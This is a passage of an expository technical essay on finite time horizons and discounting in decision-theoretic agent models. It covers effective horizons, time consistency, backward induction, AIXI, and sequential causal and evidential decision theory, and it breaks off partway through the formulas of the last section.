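# Finite time horizons in decision-theoretic models of agents: why they are convenient and what they cost

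## What a time horizon is and the ways to set one

In decision theory, a time horizon is the point after which a model of an agent stops counting the results of the agent's actions. Any model of an agent that acts more than once needs a horizon or a substitute for one, because an action can keep having results for as long as the agent and its surroundings last. *Planning Horizon*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, contrasts a dog, which comes when called for a reward a little later but plausibly does nothing for a goal months away, with people, who work this year to get a holiday next year. It also describes a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient, and so plans over two stages, and a legged robot whose balance controller has to plan to go on forever because the robot can always fall over.

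The simplest way to set a horizon is to pick a last step in advance and ignore everything after it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) does this as an explicit simplification. Its agent counts utility only up to a step $m$, after which the agent is presumably "retired". A fixed last step may shorten the proofs without changing the agent's choices, or the conclusions may depend on it. We need a precise statement of what the agent maximizes to tell which is the case.

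### The agent model

The standard model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and, in many models, a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network, observes through cameras and other sensors, and may receive its reward from a human supervisor.

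A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. Both rules take the whole history as input because the past can matter in arbitrary ways. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row, so the value of tonight's pizza depends on last night's dinner.

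(Terminology note: some authors speak of reward and others of utility. "Utility" here covers both, and $r_i$ stands for the utility that arrives at step $i$. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a more general setup, which assigns utility to whole histories and can do without rewards.)

The agent should choose the policy with the greatest total utility, but with no last step the total is often useless. A policy that earns one unit at every step and a policy that earns two units at every step both add up to infinity, so the sum cannot rank them. The usual repair is to attach a weight $\gamma_i$ to each step, with weights that have a finite sum. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, writes the value of the future from step $k$ onward in a form that covers most of the literature. With an expectation added for environments that involve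 chance, it reads

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i\right],\qquad \Gamma_k=\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i .$$

The expectation is over the histories that the policy and the environment can produce from step $k$ on. The weights alone determine the horizon, and $\Gamma_k$ is the total weight remaining. Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever each step's utility is between 0 and 1, and doesn't change which policy is best.

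### Five ways to set the horizon

A simple example helps distinguish the ways to set a time horizon. Suppose that at step $k$ the agent can choose either one unit of utility immediately or two units 20 steps later, and that none of its other actions affect its utility.

With a **fixed lifetime**, the weights are 1 up to a last step $m$ and 0 afterwards. If $m=100$, the agent waits for the two units when the offer comes at step 80 or earlier. After step 80 it takes the one unit, because the larger payment would come after its lifetime ends. Someone has to know $m$ beforehand, which Hutter points out is often unrealistic, since how long people are willing to let a system run tends to depend on how well it performs.

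With a **moving horizon**, the agent at each step $k$ looks ahead over a window of constant length $h$, from step $k$ to step $k+h-1$. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth work like this, using a rough score for each position at the edge of the window. With a window of 10 steps, the agent takes the one unit at any age, and with a window of 21 or more, it waits. A moving horizon needs a new list of weights for each age, instead of the single list in the formula above. For example, with a ten-step window, step 30 has weight 0 when the agent is at step 5 and weight 1 when it is at step 25. An agent whose weights shift in this way can abandon its own plans, a defect that economists and computer scientists call time inconsistency.

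**Geometric discounting** uses powers of a number below 1 as weights, $\gamma_i=\gamma^i$. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, so an agent compares a reward now with a reward 20 steps later the same way at step 1,000 as at step 1. If the choice is between one unit now and two units 20 steps later, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ takes the one unit, because the two delayed units are worth $2\times0.95^{20}\approx0.72$. It would wait if $\gamma$ were above about 0.966. Geometric discounting is the most common choice in economics and reinforcement learning, partly because the algebra is easy.

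**Discounting with a horizon that grows with age.** If the weights fall more slowly than any geometric sequence, for instance $\gamma_i=1/(i(i+1))$, the agent looks further ahead as it ages. With these weights, it takes the one unit if the offer comes at step 47 or earlier, and waits for the two units if it comes at step 48 or later. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports the same switch in a simulation where an agent chose repeatedly between an instant and a delayed reward, with weights that fell as a power of time. The agent took the instant reward at first, switched to the delayed one after a while, and soon chose it consistently. It already knew its environment, so the change came from the weights alone.

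**Long-run average.** The last method drops the weights and ranks policies by

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i .$$

For any finite $m$, the average is the total divided by a constant, so maximizing it gives the same policy as maximizing the total over a fixed lifetime. As $m$ goes to infinity, the average may not converge. When it does, rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect the limit, so an agent that maximizes the limit is indifferent between the one unit and the two. In simple environments, it is also indifferent between acting well from the start and acting at random for the first million steps.

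The textbook lists one more type, the indefinite horizon, for an agent that must reach some place but does not know how many steps the trip will take. This type needs no separate weights, because the environment can give zero reward after arrival, and any method above that covers enough future steps will then work.

### Effective horizon

Discounted models have no last step, yet in practice they have a horizon, because the far future carries hardly any weight. Hutter measures it by the number of steps that use up half of the weight still to come:

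$$h_k^{\text{eff}}=\min\{h\ge 0:\ \Gamma_{k+h}\le \tfrac12\,\Gamma_k\}.$$

For geometric weights, $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k=\gamma^h$, which equals one half when $h=\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, $h$ is about 13.5 steps, whatever the agent's age. Hutter remarks that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

The weight $1/(k(k+1))$ equals $1/k-1/(k+1)$, so in the sum from $k$ onward everything cancels except $1/k$, which gives $\Gamma_k=1/k$. The ratio $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k=k/(k+h)$ falls to one half when $h=k$, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter finds some appeal in this, since people aged $k$ years seldom seem to plan their lives for more than about the next $k$ years.

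The table follows Hutter, and "~" marks results that hold approximately at large $k$. The last column, used later, gives the remaining weight divided by the current weight.

| Weights | $\gamma_k$ | $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon at age $k$ | $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime ($k\le m$) | 1 up to $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $(m-k+1)/2$ | $m-k+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
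| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power ($\varepsilon>0$) | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | ~ $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ | ~ $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | ~ $k/\varepsilon$ |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | ~ $1/\ln k$ | ~ $k^2$ | ~ $k\ln k$ |

An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps has an effective horizon of 50 steps at the start and 5 by step 91. Its effective horizon shrinks as it ages, while that of an agent with geometric discounting stays constant and those of the other agents grow.

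The share of one half is a convention. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps until only a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight is left, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small number. The choice of share matters when comparing weights of different shapes. At age 14, a geometric agent with $\gamma=0.95$ and an agent with quadratic weights have almost the same effective horizon by the one-half measure. But 99% of the geometric agent's remaining weight falls within the next 90 steps, while the quadratic agent takes 1,386 steps to reach the same share, so distant events can affect its choices more.

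The effective horizon an agent needs depends on the task. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but plainly too short for chess, and Hutter notes that for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one. Geometric discounting therefore still requires choosing a time scale, but the choice is implicit in the discount factor. For example, $\gamma=0.95$ gives an effective horizon of 13.5 steps.

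The effective horizon also determines how discounted value relates to the long-run average. Suppose utility arrives in lengthening runs: one step of 1, two steps of 0, three steps of 1, four steps of 0, and so on. The long-run average is one half. Geometrically discounted value does not converge but swings ever closer to 1 and to 0, because at the start of a long run the effective horizon ends well inside that run. With quadratic weights, the value converges to one half because the horizon grows in proportion to age and so covers more and more runs. Hutter proves that for every bounded sequence of utilities, and for all weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the long-run average and the limit of the discounted value are equal whenever both exist. For the power weights in the table, where the horizon grows in proportion to age, each limit exists exactly when the other does.

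### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount looks like impatience, but it has a second reading. Take an agent that is not impatient at all and counts every unit of utility equally. After each step, however, it has a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of stopping for good, with no utility afterwards. Starting from step $k$ it collects $r_k$ for certain, $r_{k+1}$ with probability $\gamma$, $r_{k+2}$ with probability $\gamma^2$, and so on. For any given stream of utilities its expected undiscounted total is

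$$r_k+\gamma r_{k+1}+\gamma^2 r_{k+2}+\ldots$$

which is the geometrically discounted sum. Both agents rank all policies alike, so nothing in their choices can show which of them one is looking at. Lattimore and Hutter give this as the philosophical justification for geometric discounting. With $\gamma=0.95$ the agent faces a 5% chance of stopping after each step and can expect 20 steps in all, counting the present one. The effective horizon of 13.5 steps is then a half-life, as with a radioactive atom.

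The same reading extends to any weights that never increase, with $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ as the chance of continuing from step $k$ to step $k+1$. The last column of the table then gives the expected number of steps left, counting the present one. For the quadratic weights, the chance of stopping after step $k$ is $2/(k+2)$, which falls from two thirds after the first step to 2% after the 98th, so an agent that has lasted a long time can expect to last a good deal longer. On this reading, the models differ in what the agent believes about when it will end. A fixed lifetime is the extreme case, in which the chance of stopping is 0 after each step before $m$ and 1 after step $m$, so the agent knows exactly when it will end. Under geometric discounting, the agent believes that the chance of stopping is the same after every step it reaches.

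The equivalence holds only if the agent's actions do not affect the chance of stopping. If reckless driving makes an early end more likely, no fixed list of weights can represent the risk, so the environment model has to include it. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal to drop the discount and put everything into the environment model. This allows much richer preferences about timing, but it works only for environments in which the expected utility still to come shrinks to zero, and it removes a direct way to set how short-sighted the agent is. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses environment models whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. On one interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies at that point, and utility then depends only on the history up to its death.

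### The horizon in a universal agent

The choice of horizon is most exposed in a model that aims to leave nothing else open. AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents at length, is a mathematical model of an agent that has unlimited computing power and must act in an environment it does not know. It takes the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaged over every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. (Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a book-length account.)

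Hutter describes the theory as parameter-free but calls the choice of horizon its "only significant arbitrariness". He finds fault with most of the options above. A fixed lifetime has to be known, and a geometric discount introduces an arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need, but he is uneasy on theoretical grounds about limiting the agent's foresight from the outset. In 2003 he favoured weights of $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. These weights make the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. In 2006 he recommended quadratic weights instead.

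Later work has not settled how to set the horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with a computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which develops a related agent, uses geometric discounting and notes that some other discount sequences would complicate the analysis and implementation.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon $m$ matters. He thought it might be of marginal importance as long as $m$ is very large and simple to describe, and he suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ steps. But he thought it could also turn out to be a central topic for planning in any AI system. He conjectured that letting $m$ go to infinity gives correct behaviour in a broad, loosely defined class of environments, but he also constructed an environment in which this makes the agent earn no reward.

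## Why a fixed final date is convenient

When a model gives an agent a fixed lifetime, total utility is finite, an optimal policy exists, and a simple method can find it. The agent also never has a reason to abandon its own plans. Other ways of setting the horizon can provide most of these properties, but they need extra conditions or harder proofs.

### A finite total and a best policy

If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, the total over $m$ steps lies between 0 and $m$, so it is always clear which of two policies earns more. Everitt and colleagues fix $m$ for this reason.

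The range from 0 to 1 is mostly a convenience. Someone who measures utility between −5 and 20 can shift and rescale it to fit, and every policy's total changes in the same way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the environment's probabilities add up to 1. If they add up to less because the agent may die along the way, adding a constant to each step's utility makes a longer life worth more, which can change the best policy.

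Even a model with a last step needs some bound on utility. A single draw from a lottery that pays $2^n$ units of utility with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n=1,2,3,\ldots$, has infinite expected utility, because each possible prize adds 1 to the expectation. Models usually exclude such lotteries by allowing only finitely many percepts, which leaves finitely many possible utilities and therefore a largest one.

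The same assumption, together with finitely many actions, guarantees a best policy. Take an agent with two actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of three steps. A deterministic policy (one that never randomizes) has to settle one choice at the first step, two at the second (one for each percept the agent might have received) and four at the third. That makes seven choices between two actions, or $2^7=128$ policies. (This ignores histories that the policy's own actions rule out, since they can't affect its value.) With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $|\mathcal E|$ percepts the number is

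$$|\mathcal A|^{\,1+|\mathcal E|+|\mathcal E|^2+\ldots+|\mathcal E|^{m-1}} .$$

An agent with two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of ten steps has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, about $9\times10^{307}$. This number is huge but finite, so at least one of the policies has the highest value. Randomizing can't improve on it, because the value of a randomizing policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic ones. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) gives the corresponding result that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the horizon is finite and there are finitely many states and actions.

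Without a last step there are infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of values may have no largest member. For example, the numbers $\frac12,\frac23,\frac34,\ldots$ keep increasing towards 1 without reaching it, so none of them is the largest. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a best policy still exists if actions and observations are finite in number and the value of the far future shrinks to zero under all policies at once. Any weights with a finite sum satisfy the second condition. The proof takes more work than counting policies. They show that every infinite sequence of policies contains a subsequence whose members agree with some limit policy for longer and longer stretches, and that two policies which agree for long enough have nearly the same value.

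### Solving the last decision first

Nobody can find the best of $2^{1023}$ policies by trying them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a similar calculation that the mathematician Richard Bellman made in the 1950s. If a process has ten stages with ten possible choices at each, treating it as a single problem means evaluating $10^{10}$ combinations. At one per second, that takes about 2.77 million hours, or more than 300 years.

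Bellman's solution was the principle of optimality. In an optimal policy, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it led to. So we can solve the last decision first, for every situation in which the agent might face it, and then work backward. If there are ten stages, with ten possible situations at each stage and ten choices in each situation, this takes 1,000 evaluations, or about 17 minutes at the same speed.

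The method is easiest to write down for a Markov decision process, an environment in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Let $V_n(s)$ be the greatest expected utility that the agent can still collect from state $s$ with $n$ steps left, and let $r(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ there. With no steps left there is nothing to collect, so $V_0(s)=0$. After that,

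$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\right],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor (1 if the agent does not discount). *CertRL* (2020), a library of computer-checked proofs about Markov decision processes, includes a proof of this rule. The argument is short:

- The value of a plan for $n+1$ steps is the expected utility of its first step plus the discounted value of the other $n$ steps.
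- The later choices can't affect the first step's utility, so the agent loses nothing by making them as good as possible.
- It can pick the best continuation separately for each state it might land in.
- Only the first action is then left to choose, and the formula compares the options.

The general agent model has no states to rely on, because the environment may respond to the whole history. The same idea still works. Write $h_{<i}$ for the history before step $i$ and $\mu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)$ for the probability of percept $e_i$ after that history and action $a_i$. For an undiscounted lifetime of $m$ steps, the best attainable value from step $t$ is

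$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \cdots\ \max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ (r_t+\ldots+r_m)\prod_{i=t}^{m}\mu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

The innermost maximum is the last decision, so the calculation again begins at the end. Everitt and colleagues define their value functions the same way, with a value of zero after step $m$. They also need a finite $m$ to use a whole future policy as evidence, since an infinite policy typically has probability zero. The calculation takes more work than in a Markov decision process, because with two actions and two percepts, every further step multiplies the number of histories by four. In a Markov decision process, one calculation covers all histories that end in the same state, so the work grows only in proportion to the lifetime.

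Backward induction finds the best action after every history, including unlikely ones. This is a stronger result than a high value at the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value at the first step need not stay within $\varepsilon$ later on. For instance, it might act terribly after a one-in-a-thousand history, which hardly lowers its value at the start but greatly lowers its value once that history has occurred.

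### An example: take or invest

Suppose an agent discounts future utility with $\gamma=0.9$ and has a fixed last step. In state A, it can receive one unit of utility and stay in A, or receive nothing now and move to state B. State B yields two units at every step, and the agent never leaves it.

The value of being in B is 2 with one step left, $2+0.9\times2=3.8$ with two, and $2+0.9\times3.8=5.42$ with three. We can now find the value of being in A by working backward from the last step.

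With one step left, taking gives 1 and investing gives 0, because the agent would arrive in B too late to collect anything. The agent takes, so $V_1(A)=1$.

With two steps left, taking gives $1+0.9\times1=1.9$. Investing gives $0+0.9\times2=1.8$, since the agent collects from B once. The agent therefore takes again, so $V_2(A)=1.9$. Without discounting, the two options would tie at 2.

With three steps left, taking gives $1+0.9\times1.9=2.71$ and investing gives $0.9\times3.8=3.42$. Now the agent invests.

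| Steps left | Value of B | Take in A | Invest in A | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | take |
| 2 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.80 | take |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.71 | 3.42 | invest |
| 4 | 6.88 | 4.08 | 4.88 | invest |
| 5 | 8.19 | 5.39 | 6.19 | invest |

With four or more steps left, investing now is better by exactly 0.8 than taking one unit first and investing at the next step. Taking first gains the agent 1 now but delays its entry into B by one step, so it misses a reward of 2 at the next step, which is worth 1.8 now. The best policy is therefore to invest with three or more steps left and to take with one or two.

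### Keeping to a plan

The calculation in the table also shows why an agent with a fixed lifetime sticks to its plans. Suppose the lifetime is ten steps. When the agent plans at step 1, it works out what to do at step 4 by solving a problem with seven steps left. When it reaches step 4, there are seven steps left, so repeating the calculation gives the same numbers and the same action.

An agent with a moving three-step horizon plans at step 1 as if step 3 were the last. It counts two steps left at step 2, so it plans to take if it is in state A then. But when step 2 comes, the window has moved and it counts three steps left again, so it invests, even though it has learned nothing new. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

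The change of mind does no harm here, but it can be disastrous elsewhere. Hutter describes an agent that can claim a reward once, at a step of its choosing, and receives $(k-1)/k$ if it claims at step $k$. The reward is 0 at step 1, $1/2$ at step 2, $2/3$ at step 3, and so on towards 1. With a lifetime of $m$, the agent waits until step $m$ to claim. For $m=100$ it gets 0.99, the most it could get in that time.

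If the agent instead has a moving window of two steps, at step $k$ it can claim $(k-1)/k$ or plan to claim $k/(k+1)$ at the next step. The second amount is larger, so it waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never claims and ends up with nothing. A longer window doesn't help, because an agent that looks a million steps ahead always plans to claim at the last step of its window.

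Geometric discounting keeps the agent from waiting forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the agent waits at step 3, because $0.9\times\frac34=0.675$ is slightly more than the $\frac23$ it would get by claiming. At step 4, waiting is worth $0.9\times\frac45=0.72$ and claiming is worth 0.75, so it claims. At step 1, it would also have planned to claim at step 4.

Lattimore and Hutter say that moving windows still seem to cause serious trouble only rarely in game playing, presumably because in most games rewards don't keep growing slightly with delay. They also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose by changing its mind, measured by the weights it had at step 1. The loss is at most the sum, over all steps, of the difference between the weights the agent uses at that step and the weights it uses at the next (plus a small allowance for the far future in problems that never end).

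With a window of equal weights, a new step enters at full weight each time the window moves, so the differences are large and the bound doesn't rule out a large loss. The bound is much more useful for an agent that discounts geometrically but computes only some number of steps ahead. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a window of 50 steps, each new step enters with a tiny weight, so the total loss is at most about 0.05, compared with a maximum possible reward of about 9. In the one-off reward problem, even a two-step window works if the agent discounts by 0.9 inside it, because the comparison at step 4 involves only steps 4 and 5. The same theorem implies that small rounding errors in a geometric discount can't cause serious inconsistency.

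### Which discount functions are time consistent

To state the general rule, let $w_{k,t}$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to utility arriving at step $t$. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights time consistent if, in every environment, the optimal policies are the same whichever step's weights the agent uses. They prove that this happens exactly when, for every step $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ with

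$$w_{k,t}=\alpha_k\,w_{1,t}\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k .$$

As the agent ages, it may change its remaining weights only by scaling them all by the same factor.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number and does not change their ranking. For the other direction, suppose the proportions do change. Then there are two dates whose relative weight differs between step 1 and step $k$, and we can use this difference to construct two policies whose ranking changes between those steps.

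Hyperbolic discounting, for example, gives utility after a delay of $n$ steps a weight of $1/(1+n)$. Seen from step 1, steps 11 and 12 have weights of $\frac1{11}$ and $\frac1{12}$, so the later date counts for about 92% as much as the earlier one. At step 11, the weights are 1 and $\frac12$, so the later date counts for only 50% as much. Suppose the agent can have either 0.7 units at step 11 or one unit at step 12. At step 1 it prefers to wait for the full unit ($\frac1{12}\approx0.083$ against $0.7\times\frac1{11}\approx0.064$), but at step 11 it takes the 0.7. The general proof uses the same construction, with an amount halfway between the two ratios. The case where a weight changes from zero to positive needs a separate but simple argument. Human choices can show the same pattern. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in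 three years, yet prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind. He worked in continuous time, where geometric discounting is usually called exponential discounting. The discrete version follows from the general rule. Let $f(n)$ be the weight for a delay of $n$ steps. The relative weight of two neighbouring dates is $f(n+1)/f(n)$ now and $f(n)/f(n-1)$ one step later. Consistency requires these to be equal for every $n$, so the ratio is a constant $\gamma$, and $f(n)$ is proportional to $\gamma^n$.

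Strotz's restriction doesn't apply to weights that depend on the date. Under a fixed lifetime, step 80 has weight 1 whether the agent is at step 5 or step 70, and the proportions between weights never change. The proportions also stay constant for the quadratic and power weights. So time consistency is a good reason to prefer a fixed lifetime to a moving horizon, but not to geometric or quadratic discounting.

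### Agents that know they will change their minds

Some agents, such as people, are inconsistent anyway. Such an agent can ignore the problem and follow whatever plan looks best at each step, as the two-step agent does with the one-off reward. It can also restrict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, expecting to have less willpower in the evening.

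If the agent can't commit to a plan, the usual approach is to treat it as a series of players, one for each step, who share a history but have different preferences. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) and much of the other work on the subject look for a policy that no player wants to deviate from if all the later players follow it. Game theorists call such a policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

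Lattimore and Hutter work through a small example. At step 1, the agent can take 4 units of reward and finish, or take 1 unit and go on. If it goes on, at step 2 it can take either 3 units, or 1 unit followed by 3 more at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

At step 1, going on and then being patient looks best to the agent. It values that plan at $2\times1+1\times1+2\times3=9$ and finishing immediately at $2\times4=8$. But at step 2 it won't be patient, because it will then value taking 3 units at once at 9 and the patient option at only $3\times1+1\times3=6$. Going on therefore leads to 1 unit and then 3, which the agent values at step 1 at $2\times1+1\times3=5$. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 units at step 1, while one that doesn't goes on, expecting 9, and gets 5.

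This is backward induction again, with different weights at each step, and it needs a last self to start from. To see what happens without one, we can return to the one-off reward and the two-step window. Suppose first that the offer expires after step $m$. The self at step $m$ claims. The self at $m-1$ waits, because it knows that the next self will claim a slightly larger amount inside its window. The self at $m-2$ claims, because it knows that the next self will wait and that the claim at step $m$ lies outside its own window. The choices alternate in this way back to step 1. If $m$ is even, the agent plans to claim at every even step and claims one half at step 2. If $m$ is odd, it plans to claim at every odd step, and the first claim that pays anything is two thirds at step 3.

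If the offer never expires, there is no last self to decide between the two patterns. Lattimore and Hutter show that these patterns are the only equilibria of the infinite game. They point out that the first self can pick the better one because it moves first, but they regard the lack of a unique answer as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

They also prove that at least one equilibrium exists under the same conditions that guarantee an optimal policy. They cut off all utility after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, and solve each finite game backward from its last self. Some subsequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game. So even the proof for the infinite case relies on games with a last step.

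Wei and Yong (2025), in *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon*, run into the same obstacle with systems that change continuously and at random. Working backward fails, they write, because the "final player does not exist". Their remedy is to assume that people become rational about the distant future, so that discounting is exactly exponential for all delays longer than some $T_0$. They then split the problem in two:

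1. Beyond $T_0$ from the present, they treat the problem as an ordinary time-consistent one and calculate its value.
2. They use that value as a final payment for the stretch between now and $T_0$, which gives them an end point from which to solve the game among selves.

The construction depends mostly on this assumption. The assumption concerns delays rather than dates, so a self who arrives at the later date will still discount its own near future non-exponentially, as every earlier self does, but the construction treats that self as if it didn't. Wei and Yong also leave open whether the equation for the first stretch always has a solution.

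Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, do without a last player. They look for a policy that is best for the present self if every later self follows it. They first add a small bonus for randomizing, which makes the best response change smoothly, and use a fixed-point theorem to show that such a policy exists. Then they let the bonus shrink to zero.

The resulting equilibrium sometimes has to involve randomizing. Cao and Wang cite earlier work in which a problem with finitely many states has no deterministic equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter's equilibria are deterministic, but their policies can depend on the whole history, as the odd and even patterns do. Finding the equilibrium is also harder than backward induction. A natural method is to guess a policy, compute the best response to it, and repeat. Cao and Wang prove that this converges when discounting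 is strong enough, but give an example with two states and weak discounting in which it alternates between two policies forever.

### The policy depends on the date

A drawback of a fixed lifetime is that the agent has to know what time it is, as the take-or-invest example shows. State A is the same at every step, but the right action there changes when two steps are left. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the optimal rule generally varies from step to step when there is a last step. With geometric discounting and no last step, a Markov decision process of this kind has a stationary optimal policy, so the agent needs to look only at its current state.

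In the general agent model this requires nothing new, because the history already shows how many steps have passed. In a Markov decision process, though, we have to add a clock to the state or store a separate rule for each step. With two states and a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the policy may need up to 2,000 entries instead of two. In practice, the rule for each state is often the same at most steps. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), which applies the method to a problem in physics, divides the optimal policy into a stationary phase and a final phase in which the policy changes with time because little future reward is left. The final phase lasts two steps in the take-or-invest example, but its length varies by problem.

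At the last step, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, since no later consequence counts. This is the right way to behave if the agent does stop at step $m$, and Hutter accepts that maximizing expected reward over a fixed lifetime is correct when $m$ is known. If someone chose $m$ only to simplify the mathematics, the agent still stops investing two steps before $m$, even though that step has no significance in its environment.

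## The final date in causal and evidential decision theory

Everitt and colleagues fix a last step to compare two theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory, in problems with more than one decision. Their lifetime $m$ keeps totals finite and makes the agent stick to its plans. A discount can do both. But in one version of evidential decision theory, $m$ also lets the agent treat its whole future policy as evidence about the world, and a discount doesn't help with that.

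### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both ("two-boxing"). Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that before deciding, the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

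Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth \$990,000. If it two-boxes, the box is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth \$11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The choice can't change the contents of the box, so the probability that it is full stays at one half, which makes two-boxing worth \$501,000 and one-boxing worth \$500,000.

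If $s$ is a hidden state (here, the contents of the opaque box), the two theories use these probabilities for a percept $e$ after an action $a$:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that an outside intervention sets the action, which cuts any link from the hidden state to the action. The formulas differ only in whether the action changes the agent's belief about $s$.

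Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the main argument for two-boxing, which is that the two boxes together hold \$1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor did. Defenders of one-boxing reply that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, though some accept that a rational person would prepare for it by becoming disposed to one-box.

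### Three sequential theories

To extend these theories to many steps, Everitt and colleagues give the agent a model $\mu$ of the hidden state, the percepts and the agent's own actions. The hidden state can affect both percepts and actions. The model must give every action a positive probability, because the agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible. They accept the odd result that the agent follows a deterministic policy but has a model in which its actions are uncertain.

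Evidential decision theory then splits in two, depending on how much of the agent's behaviour counts as evidence. In the action-evidential version, the agent conditions on its next action only:

$$V^{\text{act}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\text{act}}(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big].$$

In the policy-evidential version, it also conditions on everything it plans to do afterwards, up to step $m$:

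$$V^{\text{pol}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\text{pol}}(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{t+1:m}$ stands for the event that the agent's actions from step $t+1$ to step $m$ all match the policy $\pi$. The causal version replaces conditioning with intervention:

$$V^{\text{cau}}(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},\mathrm{do}(a_t))\,\big[u(e_t)+V^{\text{cau}}(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big].$$

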